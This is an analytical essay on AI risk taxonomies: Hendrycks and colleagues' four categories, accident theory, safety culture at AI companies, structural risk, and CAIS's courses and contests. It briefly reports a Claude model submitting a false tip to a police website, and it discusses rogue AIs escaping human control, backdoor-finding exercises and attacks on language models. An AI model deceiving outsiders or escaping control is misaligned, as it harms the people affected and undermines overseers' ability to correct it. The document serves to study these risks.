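Hendrycks and colleagues drew on two schools of research that disagree about whether serious accidents are inevitable. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that they are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and in which trouble also spreads faster than people can respond, a property he called tight coupling. At Three Mile Island, a paper maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that an important valve was closed, a hazard no reactor designer would think to list.

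Perrow concluded that some technologies, including nuclear power, were too dangerous to keep. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted his diagnosis but made the milder recommendation that companies should expect accidents and stop them from growing into catastrophes.

They sought advice on how to do that from research on high reliability organizations, which run aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous systems with very few disasters. These organizations are preoccupied with failure. They study near misses, encourage people to report mistakes, and practice responding to surprises. The political scientist Todd La Porte, whose work *NASA Cultures* summarizes, added that such organizations need backup systems, decentralized decisions and outside watchers, such as congressional committees. He also warned against becoming obsessed with safety, because never launching a shuttle is also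 a failure.

Perrow and the high-reliability school disagree mainly about safeguards. High-reliability researchers think that backups and training can make up for unreliable parts. Perrow argues that each added safeguard also complicates the system, which creates new ways for it to fail.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The United States had never had an accidental nuclear war, which seemed to favor the high-reliability view, but Sagan found so many near misses that he leaned toward Perrow. A safety device caused one of them during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, later found to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring made the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin signal nuclear-armed fighters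 to take off, but an officer stopped them in time.

An organization's record can't easily settle the question. One that has avoided disaster may be reliable or lucky, and after a disaster its defenders can say that it was never a true high reliability organization. A good record is much stronger evidence of reliability for air traffic controllers, who handle millions of flights, than for an AI company, which trains only a few of its most powerful models. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves said that high-reliability practices were "not a panacea".

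*Unsafe at any AUC* adopts a middle position from Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose ideas also shaped the 2022 guide. Extra controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against that model. Redesigning the system so that the danger can't arise is better, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

Perrow's idea of coupling also suggests when an AI company has the best chance of preventing a catastrophe. A company can postpone a training run for a month. Once thousands of copies of a model are working faster than people can follow, the company may no longer be able to delay its decisions, just as reactor operators can't postpone cooling the core. This is a good reason to concentrate on decisions before training and release, as many of the chapter's proposals do.

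### Safety culture and the Swiss cheese model

The term "safety culture" came from the first international report on Chernobyl. Hendrycks and colleagues say an organization has a strong safety culture when its members see safety as a goal rather than a constraint on their work, and can discuss dangers without fear of punishment. A weak safety culture can make a good safety device useless. According to a former launch officer, the US Air Force kept the codes that unlocked its intercontinental missiles set to eight zeros until 1977.

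*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends a questioning attitude, which means continually looking for signs that something is wrong, and a security mindset, which means imagining how an attacker would make the system fail. A team with a security mindset doesn't assume that a model is safe just because no one raised a worry in a short meeting.

No single safeguard is perfect, so the Center for AI Safety proposed using several, an approach known as the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes, and a danger gets through only where the holes line up. An AI company's safeguards might include safety culture, information security, anomaly detection, transparency and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. If four safeguards each miss one danger in ten and fail independently, one danger in 10,000 gets past all four.

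*Unsafe at any AUC* objects that the model treats failures as random. Suppose one launch in ten is rushed, and tired staff and shortened tests then make every safeguard miss half the dangers. Averaged over all launches, each safeguard still catches 86%. If the misses were independent, about one danger in 2,600 would get through. Instead, about one in 160 does, almost always during a rushed launch. A race can thus weaken all of a company's safeguards at once, even if each looks good on average.

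### What Hendrycks and colleagues asked companies to do

Most of the chapter's proposals deal with who makes decisions and on what evidence. Several correspond to failures that the Rogers Commission and the House committee found at NASA.

| Proposal | What the company would do | A comparable problem at NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | Make a senior executive responsible for assessing risks and reviewing decisions to train or widely release a model | Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the launch |
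| Internal audit | Have a separate team check the company's risk management and report directly to the board | Warnings about the O-rings didn't reach the officials who made the launch decision |
| Affirmative evidence of safety | Show that its plans for training and release are safe before training starts | Engineers who opposed the launch had to show that it was unsafe |
| Staged release | Expand access gradually and fix failures along the way | The main readiness review for Challenger took place before the previous shuttle had landed |
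| More safety research | Have at least 30% of its research scientists work on reducing risks | Safety and quality programs were "grossly inadequate" |

The chapter also calls for outside red teams, plans for responding to incidents, reviews before publishing dangerous research, and security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing models. The 30% target was ambitious because, by the overview's estimate, researchers were publishing only one AI safety paper for every fifty on making AI more capable. A company could also easily appear to meet the target by renaming a team without changing its work.

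The chapter includes a short story about a company's chief risk officer. Before the company trains a new model, the officer warns that it could help hackers. The other executives reply that their competitors do much less, and the officer reluctantly agrees. A hacker then nearly breaks into a bank, but the executives decide that this turned out fine. The officer resigns, and a non-disparagement agreement keeps the warnings secret. Terrorists eventually use a later model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

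The fictional company already does part of what the chapter recommends by having its risk officer review the decision, but it goes wrong because the officer can't stop the others. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that risk officers were common in finance, but banks also show the limits of having them. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, and its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

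Requiring affirmative evidence of safety would probably have made more difference in the story, because the officer wouldn't have had to prove that the model was dangerous. NASA's engineers had the same problem. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that they didn't have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. If the managers had instead needed data showing that it was safe, the lack of data would have kept Challenger on the ground.

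### AI companies in 2026

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" by breaking its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, and he said that talking to METR was his job. All three feared that the way the company communicated about the firings had discouraged open disagreement.

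Outsiders can't tell from these statements who was right, but the dispute shows that two of the chapter's recommendations can conflict. A company needs strict rules about secrets to stop spies from stealing its models, but its employees also need to discuss dangers freely, sometimes with people outside the company. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended both and didn't explain what to do when they conflict. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, colleagues who believe the researchers may become more careful about what they say.

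In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did little damage, but the police called the delay "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. High reliability organizations try to learn from near misses like this one, which they can't do until they know about them. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, also published in October, Anthropic described several such incidents and said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

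In another case, a METR review published in November found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI development was speeding up. An affirmative case for safety is reliable only if the information in it is accurate, and a company has obvious reasons to be optimistic. METR's review is a good argument for letting outsiders check that information.

Both companies had begun to do so. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

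These arrangements go further in one respect than the internal auditors Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, because the assessors can publish their findings. They may also correct a weakness Vaughan identified in NASA's outside safety regulators, who inspected only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's own engineers considered it serious. An assessor who works inside a company can notice what the staff have stopped noticing. But the agreements cover only access and publication, and don't give assessors the authority to stop a launch.

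These cases show how companies deal with bad news, but not how likely a catastrophe is. The public knows about them because the companies or their critics disclosed them, so a company with no known incidents may just be more secretive. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that in an ideal world there would be few notable small failures, which would indicate a strong safety culture. But an organization that encourages its staff to report everything will seem to have more failures, at least at first. A lack of accidents can also be misleading. Shuttles had flown 24 missions without losing a crew before Challenger, and those successes helped convince NASA that O-ring damage was acceptable.

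### Can a company install a safety culture?

*Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, warns against treating culture as "an operating system to be installed". A company can hire a risk officer or buy an audit, but its culture consists of habits, beliefs and power relations built up over years, and these determine whether anyone listens to the officer. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate has had limited effects when the dissent wasn't sincere or colleagues saw it as a formality. Critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the outcome.

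The article doesn't discuss the 2023 overview. It cites Hendrycks and colleagues only for their 2021 list, as an example of the assumption that AI is too novel for traditional ideas about safety. It also objects to discussions of risk from hypothetical future AI. It would be unfair to accuse the overview of ignoring safety science, since it draws on many of the same disasters and much of the same research. Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote that people have to internalize safety practices, and that a company's norms are hard to change once established.

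However, the warning about culture partly applies to the overview. Its picture of the Swiss cheese model includes safety culture as one slice among several, as if a company could add it separately. But culture affects all the other slices, since it influences whether staff investigate an alarm or take a red team seriously. A company could also adopt most of the practical proposals without changing how its leaders respond to unwelcome advice.

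*Unsafe at any AUC* describes one rule that does change this. Engineers who keep large websites running often use an "error budget", which limits how much downtime a service may have over a given period. If the service exceeds the limit, the company postpones new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but they have to explain themselves afterward. The rule works because the executives agreed to it in advance, so engineers don't have to win the argument again before every launch. An AI company could similarly decide before training a model which test results would stop its release.

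A company that runs a website loses money when the site goes down, so it has its own reason to prevent failures. An AI company, however, may profit for years from taking a small risk of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment to safety has to come from outside the company, for example through regulation.

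## Do the four categories of 2023 capture structural risk?

Hendrycks and colleagues assigned a different type of cause to each of the four categories in their 2023 overview. The cause is intentional for malicious use, "environmental/structural" for the AI race, accidental for organizational risks, and internal for rogue AIs, which are AI systems that escape human control. Structural causes thus have one of the four categories, which is more than they had on the 2016 list. But that category covers only competition, and structural risk can arise in other ways.

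### Yampolskiy's taxonomy

For these types of cause, the overview cites *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which sorts AI systems by when and how they become dangerous. A system can become dangerous before or after deployment. The cause is external if somebody makes the system dangerous on purpose, somebody makes a mistake, or something in the environment affects it, and internal if the system modifies itself. These two stages and four causes make eight pathways. For example, a hacker might deliberately make a medical AI dangerous after deployment by flipping one sign in its goal, so that it tries to maximize cancer cases instead of curing them.

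Yampolskiy used "environment" for miscellaneous cases involving a system's surroundings. His examples are astronomers receiving a complete AI in a signal from another civilization and a cosmic ray flipping the one bit that kept a system friendly. Neither involves competition. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the word, added "structural", and used the category for the AI race. Citing him therefore supports sorting risks by cause, but not treating competition as one of four basic causes.

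Several other dangers also changed places. Some entries in this table are judgements, since the older schemes don't discuss every case.

| Danger | 2023 overview | Yampolskiy | Accident, misuse or structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to design a virus | Malicious use | On purpose | Misuse |
| A government uses AI surveillance to stay in power | Malicious use | On purpose | Misuse, often with structural causes |
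| Armies adopt autonomous weapons because rivals might | AI race | On purpose | Structure |
| People slowly come to depend on AI | AI race | No clear place | Structure |
| A coding slip reverses a model's goal | Organizational risks | By mistake | Accident |
| An AI exploits a badly chosen goal | Rogue AIs | By mistake | Accident |
| An AI's goals change as it modifies itself | Rogue AIs | Internal | Accident |

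Yampolskiy put robot soldiers and drones under "on purpose", and thought that deliberately harmful design was the most important problem in AI safety. Moving these weapons to the race category captures structural risk better. Although an engineer builds the weapon on purpose, the army would have the same reason to hire another if that engineer resigned.

Yampolskiy counted badly chosen goals as people's mistakes, while Hendrycks and colleagues put them under rogue AIs and called control "an inherent problem with this technology". Readers may then look for the fault in the AI system and forget to ask why a company released it. The chapter on rogue AIs does mention that competition makes it tempting to deploy imperfectly controlled systems, but the category's label, "internal", doesn't reflect this.

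Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) also started from Yampolskiy's causes when they built *The AI Risk Repository*, an MIT database of published AI risks. Their coders used "environment" only when a risk had no actor. They tried treating the environment as a kind of actor, then simplified the scheme to "human", "AI" and "other". Structural risk fits most easily under "other", along with everything the coders found ambiguous.

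The database also shows that a race is hard to assign to one type of cause. In the March 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues classed 40% of the risks from competition as intentional and 45% as unintentional. Both classifications are reasonable, because competitors act deliberately without wanting a disaster.

### Are organizational risks accidental?

The "accidental" label suits OpenAI's misplaced minus sign better than it suits NASA's Challenger disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a later survey of AI risks, uses Challenger as an example of an accident, alongside the loss of the space probe Mariner 1 because of a missing hyphen in its guidance code. It attributes the Challenger disaster to a missing O-ring, but the O-rings were there, and engineers had been studying the damage to them for years. Careful proofreading might have caught Mariner 1's missing hyphen, but NASA had come to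 accept the O-ring damage as a normal risk, and proofreading wouldn't have changed that.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), whose title uses Vaughan's term for that process, argues that AI companies may be "structurally predisposed to drift toward failure" without any negligence or malice. A company can complete every safety evaluation and still drift, because the drift happens within the evaluations. For instance, if test results get slightly worse each year, reviewers who compare each result only with the previous year's may approve them all.

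"Structure" in this argument means how an organization works, rather than how rivals affect one another. *Unsafe at any AUC* uses the word in a similar way when it argues that risk depends on the structure of a system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structure includes both, because they asked whether a better person in the same position would have faced the same pressure. At NASA, the answer was largely yes. Much of the overview's organizational chapter is therefore about structural risk too, although its label suggests otherwise, and its proposals for audits and risk officers are sensible responses to that risk.

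### One attack in three categories

Hendrycks and colleagues included a short section on how their categories of risk interact. They imagined a corporate race in which a company saves money on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone malicious uses it to do harm. The race increases organizational risk, which in turn makes malicious use more likely.

This attack belongs in three of the four categories. The overview's conclusion calls the four types of cause "proximate causes", meaning the ones closest to the harm. By that definition, the attack is malicious use, because the attacker acted last. But "proximate" is an odd word for a structural cause such as a race, which works by changing what somebody does later and so would hardly ever be the closest cause.

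This case is hard to classify under other definitions too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, counts a harm as structural only if changing one person's behavior wouldn't have prevented it. The attack isn't structural by that test unless a second attacker would have exploited the same leak.

The overlap makes it difficult to count or rank the categories. Suppose a company in a race has a 20% chance of leaking a dangerous model, and would have a 5% chance if it weren't racing. If terrorists have a 10% chance of successfully using a leaked model, the risk of an attack is 2%. Ending the race would cut it to 0.5%, so one could blame the race for 75% of the risk. Perfect security or an absence of terrorists would remove the whole risk, so one could also blame 100% of it on poor security and 100% on terrorists, which brings the total to 275%.

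According to the overview, a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. That may be true, but it doesn't mean that malicious use or poor security is a less likely cause, because all three can contribute to the same catastrophe.

Surveys of experts have the same problem. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes on current trends. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%. If they all described the same few events, it could be as low as the highest single estimate. A government can still use such a survey to decide what to study first, but it can't combine the estimates into a total risk without knowing how much the categories overlap.

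### Categories as places to intervene

The best reply to these objections is that Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their list to guide action. They called the categories "risk sources that warrant intervention" and ended each chapter with suggestions. A government that wants to prevent attacks needs to know how much each measure would help and what it would cost, and it doesn't need shares that add up to 100% for that. In the example above, halving the racing company's chance of a leak would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. That is less than ending the race would achieve, but the company could do it without anyone else's agreement.

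Even then, the combined benefit is smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Ending the race alone cuts the risk by 1.5 percentage points and halving leaks alone cuts it by 1, which adds up to more than the entire 2% risk. Doing both cuts it by 1.75 points, to 0.25%. Anyone choosing between measures has to consider which ones are already in place.

The suggestions also cross the boundaries between categories, so a reader looking for structural remedies has to search the whole overview, not just the chapter with the structural label. In their chapter on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended legal liability for AI developers. Liability makes carelessness expensive for companies, so it could be just as useful against a corporate race. In the chapter on rogue AIs, they proposed that the United States, Britain, China and other countries create a shared off-switch for AI systems,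 which rivals could build only if they trusted or could check one another.

Another solution is to describe pathways to disaster instead of assigning each disaster a cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a framework by Chin that does this for six risks, including cyberattacks and geopolitical conflict, and treats sudden and gradual loss of control separately. The attack in the overview would then be one pathway, with several points where someone could interrupt it. But a collection of pathways is much harder to remember and teach than four headings.

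### Does structure lie beneath the other categories?

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divided structural risks into three kinds by where they start. The first kind starts with a feature of society, as when economic competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly. The second starts with an AI system, as when a social media algorithm changes people's political views. The third consists of feedback loops, in which society and technology keep making each other more dangerous.

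Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves described such a loop in their second example of how risks interact. In it, a race and weak safety practices lead researchers to mistake general progress in AI for progress in safety. Models improve faster, which intensifies competition and leaves less time to learn how to control them. Eventually, a company releases a powerful model and loses control of it.

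Kilian cites the 2021 list among work on well-known technical failures and sees structure as "foundational" to more direct threats such as accidents and attacks. If Kilian is right, the overview's four categories shouldn't be treated as parallel, because one of them helps to produce the other three. The overview's own examples support this view, since all three of its detailed examples of how the risks combine begin with competition.

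*Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. But if "structural" applies to nearly every risk, it doesn't help anyone choose what to work on. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by the governance researcher Sam Clarke, warns that the category will have vague boundaries if people define it as risks in which structural causes are especially important. "AI race" is a narrower category but a clearer one, since people can usually tell whether two companies are competing.

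### Structural harm without a race

The narrower category is clearer, but it leaves out structural causes that don't involve competition. One of Kilian's examples is the custom of sharing software openly. Developers publish their work because they value openness and expect others to do the same. If they publish a model with dangerous abilities, they can't recall it, and users can remove its safeguards with a little further training.

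Hendrycks and colleagues discussed a similar problem under malicious use, in which several research groups have a model that could help people make biological weapons and each group decides for itself whether to publish it. If 20 groups judge independently and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one publishes. This can happen even if all 20 are careful, well-intentioned and not competing with each other. A terrorist still has to misuse the model before anyone is harmed, but the high chance of publication comes from the number of separate decisions.

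Hendrycks and colleagues put dependence on AI in their race chapter, although they thought people might hand over work simply "out of convenience". *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) raises a related concern about people misusing AI tools when making uncertain judgements. It argues that incentives and connections between people could turn such misuse into a risk for the whole of society.

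*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a fuller theory of how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight in wars. A government that can rely on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues expected competition to speed up this process, but a treaty that ended the AI race wouldn't by itself restore citizens' bargaining power.

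Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), published in the same month as the overview, sorts risks by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act together, and whether they cause it deliberately. The first of its six types is diffusion of responsibility, in which many people contribute to the harm and no one in particular is accountable. In one of its stories, employers use a freely available program to predict whether job applicants will be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, some of them turn to crime, and the predictions seem to come true.

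None of the overview's four categories fits that story well. The employers aren't malicious or racing one another, no single organization has had an accident, and the program hasn't gone rogue. The story fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structure well, because replacing one employer with a kinder one would barely change the outcome.

Concentration of power is harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues put it under malicious use in their overview and call it "top-down" misuse, but they also describe how it could begin innocently. A government worried about terrorism might restrict AI to a trusted few and watch everyone else closely, which could prepare the way for a lasting dictatorship. Slattery and colleagues classed 35% of published descriptions of this risk as intentional, 33% as unintentional and 31% as unclear. The remedy for malice is to stop a would-be tyrant, but if the problem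 is structural, well-meaning governments need limits on their power too. The overview does recommend limiting surveillance.

A risk's place in a list affects whether people find it later. In their database, Slattery and colleagues recorded competition, governance failure and concentration of power for the 2023 overview, but not loss of human agency, although the overview describes people losing the ability to govern themselves. For the 2022 guide, they recorded loss of agency, which had its own heading, "enfeeblement", but not competition, which the guide mentioned mainly as a cause of other problems.

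### Were the CAIS lists unusual?

The same database shows how often other lists include structural causes. To classify the effects of AI, Slattery and colleagues started with an existing taxonomy of language model risks, which covered topics such as discrimination, misinformation and job quality. The taxonomy had no category for competition between developers or for governance failure, so they added both.

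By March 2026 the database contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of these documents, 21% covered competition, 27% covered governance failure, and 78% covered failures or limitations of AI systems themselves. Most documents still leave competition out, so the overview is unusual in giving it a whole chapter, and it was even more unusual when it came out. Only 12% of the frameworks in the database's first release, in August 2024, covered competition, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance*.

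The increase doesn't prove that the overview influenced anyone. Slattery and colleagues found the first 43 documents mainly through a systematic search and added the other 31 on the recommendation of experts, who may have been more interested in races. The figures also measure only whether a document mentions a risk, and competition accounts for 1% of the individual risks in the database.

Some newer lists have four categories similar to the overview's, but with a broader category in place of the AI race. The MIT AI Risk Repository describes a 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI that divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The category "systemic risks" is broad enough to include the employers in Critch and Russell's story, but it gives less idea of what to do about them.

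The word "systemic" is also confusing because its meaning varies between documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" for AI's broad effects on society, such as changes in the job market. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. Neither use quite matches the meaning of "systemic hazard" in the 2022 guide.

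### Broad and targeted interventions

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from the connections between risks that "the time has come" for "broad" interventions to reduce existential risk. Earlier efforts had mostly focused on "targeted" ones, such as technical research on controlling AI. Broad interventions address lesser harms and indirect causes that could make an existential catastrophe more likely. Disinformation, cyberattacks, automation and concentration of power already hurt people, and AI could make each much worse. A society that gets used to these harms may "drift into danger".

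This reasoning is structural, because it looks for conditions that make many disasters more likely. But a broad intervention doesn't necessarily change anyone's incentives. For example, the overview suggests monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which would help against both natural epidemics and terrorist attacks. This is a good idea, and about as broad as a safety measure can be, but it would leave AI companies under the same pressure as before. Liability, safety regulation and international agreements are structural in a stricter sense, since they change the consequences of carelessness for a company or country.

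Broad measures also compete with targeted ones for money and people. Even if disinformation could contribute to a catastrophe, another million dollars might do more good in control research. Hendrycks and colleagues offered no way to compare the two, although they said that rogue AIs required a greater share of technical work than the other categories. Their argument is most convincing when a single measure would block several pathways. For example, a liability law that led companies to spend more on security would make leaks less likely whether a terrorist, a thief or a foreign spy wanted the model.

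## Did courses, prizes, grants and advocacy pass the categories on?

In the summer of 2022, CAIS released a free online course called Introduction to ML Safety. It covered the four areas of the 2021 list, including systemic safety, which had been called "external safety" until a few months earlier. Over the next few years CAIS also ran contests, published a textbook and lobbied for a law. The structural ideas carried over better into some of these formats than others. For example, a race between two companies is easy to explain in a lecture but hard to include in a programming exercise.

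### The machine learning safety course

Hendrycks spent eight months preparing the course. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* explained that Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals program had given hundreds of people a conceptual overview of the field. But no course taught safety research based on experiments with ML models, and most reading material assumed readers were already open to worrying about existential risk. CAIS wanted a course that an ordinary ML researcher could take and a university could adopt.

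| Part of the course | Lectures | Programming assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 2 | 1 |
| Hazard analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring | 5 | 2 |
| Alignment | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | 3 | 0 |
| Existential risk and review | 5 | 0 |

Systemic safety had three of the 23 planned lectures, as many as alignment, but it was the only one of the four research areas for which the announcement listed no written or programming assignment. Students practiced attacking image classifiers and finding hidden backdoors, but only watched videos about forecasting and cyberdefense. A student looking for a first research project would probably choose something they had already practiced.

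The announcement said that AI could improve "sociotechnical factors like decision making ability and safety culture", but the three lectures covered tools for better decisions, cyberdefense and cooperative AI, and none was about safety culture. The lecture on cooperative AI taught some game theory, such as the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if each trusts the other not to run off after a hare. A student could easily apply that to two companies deciding whether to delay a release, but the lecture was about getting AI systems to cooperate. CAIS also left out any area that had no experimental ML component, which excluded most research on competition between companies.

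The hazard analysis lectures contained more structural reasoning. They covered the risk equation from the 2022 guide, several models of how accidents happen, and "black swans", meaning extreme events without precedent. The announcement also defended applying safety engineering to AI, pointing out that it has helped industries that face powerful adversaries, such as defense and information security. This partly answers the objection that safety engineers learned their lessons from machines that don't try to outwit anyone, though a human hacker is a much weaker opponent than a superintelligence would be.

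### A summer with 63 graduates

CAIS first tried the course on students in ML Safety Scholars, a summer program mostly for undergraduates. Woodside reported in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that more than 450 people applied, just over 100 got in and 63 graduated. CAIS paid students $4,500 for nine weeks, so the graduates' stipends totaled roughly $280,000.

Many of the students needed to learn machine learning first. The curriculum in *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars* devoted five of the eight weeks of lectures to machine learning and deep learning, and three to safety. Systemic safety shared the last week with existential risk. The deep learning material proved harder than expected, and Woodside estimated that students spent only about two weeks on safety. If they fell behind steadily, systemic safety probably lost the most time because it came near the end.

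The assigned readings taught more structural thinking than the lectures did. Students read the 2021 list in the fifth week, and in the sixth they watched an introduction to accident theory by Nancy Leveson, whose work underlies the 2022 guide. They then had to pick a problem from another part of life, such as malaria or putting off homework, and explain it first as a chain of events and then through the systemic factors behind it. The exercise is good because students can't do it by memorizing a list of risks.

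In the eighth week, the students read the 2022 guide with its appendices and had to name a strength or weakness that the guide didn't mention. The discussion questions also covered possible objections to the proposals, including how ML tools might lead politicians to make worse decisions and whether plenty of people would work on cyberdefense anyway, without safety researchers.

The curriculum addressed competition between developers most directly through an essay from outside CAIS, by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky. He contrasted a "caution" frame, in which the main danger is building powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it, with a "competition" frame, in which the main danger is that the wrong people build it first. The curriculum asked students which frame was more plausible and whether people overrated the competition frame. To answer carefully, students would have had to consider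 whether fear of losing a race helps to cause one.

In an anonymous survey, 44 of the 63 graduates said the program had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. The 41 students who dropped out didn't take part, and the answers concern AI safety in general rather than races or organizations. Some graduates became less interested in doing safety research. Woodside didn't count this as a failure, because those graduates might help in some other way.

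*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* used models built for CAIS to estimate the benefit of the summer program in "quality-adjusted research years", and counted only technical safety research. A graduate who went on to design an excellent audit law would therefore have added nothing to the estimate. The models were meant to inform CAIS's decisions without settling them, but an organization that measures only technical research will find it easier to justify paying for more of it.

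### Later cohorts and the textbook

That autumn CAIS began offering a shorter version of the summer program, which *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* described as an eight-week course for students who already knew deep learning. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* ran from 20 February to 21 April 2023. Its two online cohorts reached about 100 students, researchers and engineers, by CAIS's count.

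In a later version of the syllabus, systemic safety had its own week, with the whole 2023 overview as the assigned reading. The chapters on AI races and organizational risks were therefore taught under the heading of systemic safety, alongside the same three lectures on ML tools. This usefully stretched the category well beyond its definition. The coding exercises changed less. Students chose two of four, on deep learning, adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and machine ethics.

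BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit whose courses grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, also used the overview as a reading, which brought it to students who had never taken a CAIS course.

Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, came out in December 2024. It begins with a chapter based on the 2023 overview and has separate chapters on safety engineering, complex systems, collective action problems and governance. The ML course required a background in machine learning, but the textbook includes a chapter explaining what readers need to know about AI. CAIS offers a free online course based on the book.

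The safety engineering chapter expands on the 2022 guide's risk equation, nines of reliability and accident models. The chapter on complex systems explains why a system made of well-understood parts can behave in ways nobody predicted, and why optimizing one part heavily can make the whole system worse. Both chapters explain in more detail the theory that the overview covered in a few pages in its chapter on organizations.

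The textbook's chapter on collective action problems adds the most to the earlier lists. The overview mainly asserted that rational leaders could end up in a catastrophe nobody wanted. The textbook works through the game theory, including how repeated dealings and institutions can help rivals cooperate. It also uses an explanation of war from political science: two governments may fight, even though both know a peaceful bargain would leave them better off, because one of them can't make a believable promise.

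In an invented example of this, two states disagree over how to divide something worth 100 next year. A war would do 10 in damage to each side, and today each has an even chance of winning, so each would expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting now. Next year, better AI will raise State B's chance of winning to 80%. State B could then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war and would accept no less in a bargain, which would leave State A with at most 30. State A therefore does better by attacking now, when it can expect 40. Both states would prefer a deal that gave State A 45 and State B 55 to fighting now, but State B will have no reason to honor it once it is stronger.

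This danger comes from how quickly the balance of power changes. In the example, State A attacks even if State B is building its AI carefully and has no hostile plans. An ML researcher can't remove the incentive to attack by making a model safer. If the safety work makes the model more useful to an army, it could even increase the shift in power.

CAIS also took these questions to people outside computer science. In 2023 it paid for a dozen philosophers to spend seven months on AI safety, and it counted 21 papers from the fellowship. It held a three-day workshop for 20 legal academics, policy researchers and policymakers, some of whom later founded a consortium of legal scholars.

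CAIS's main offer to technical researchers was free computing power, which about 200 people were using by November 2023. This helps most with experiments on large models. Someone studying why engineers ignore alarms needs little computing power but does need permission to spend time in a company. CAIS's support for technical researchers and for those who study organizations largely followed the division of labor that Hendrycks and colleagues set out in 2021.

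### From "systemic safety" to "safety applications"

The 2022 NeurIPS workshop was CAIS's best chance to introduce systemic safety to working researchers. Its organizers believed that no workshop at a top ML conference had explicitly discussed existential risk before. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* invited papers in the four areas and offered $50,000 for the best ones, and another $50,000 for explaining a paper's link to existential risk. The organizers reserved neither sum for a particular area, so researchers had no financial reason to choose systemic safety over a more familiar subject.

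*ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter published on the day of the workshop, described 15 of the papers its writers found most interesting. Most were about attacks on models, unusual inputs, reward and the inner workings of neural networks. Two came close to systemic safety. One was about whether malware writers could fool language models that detect malware. The other was about what alignment would mean for individuals, organizations and countries at once, with rules about online content as its example.

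The malware paper could also count as robustness research. Two out of 15 is only a rough guide, because the newsletter's writers may have preferred other subjects. But the result is unsurprising, because the call for papers was addressed to ML researchers, who mostly submit what they were already working on. CAIS's larger contests at the conference also dealt with models. In 2023 it helped run a competition on finding hidden backdoors and on attacking language models, which drew more than 125 teams.

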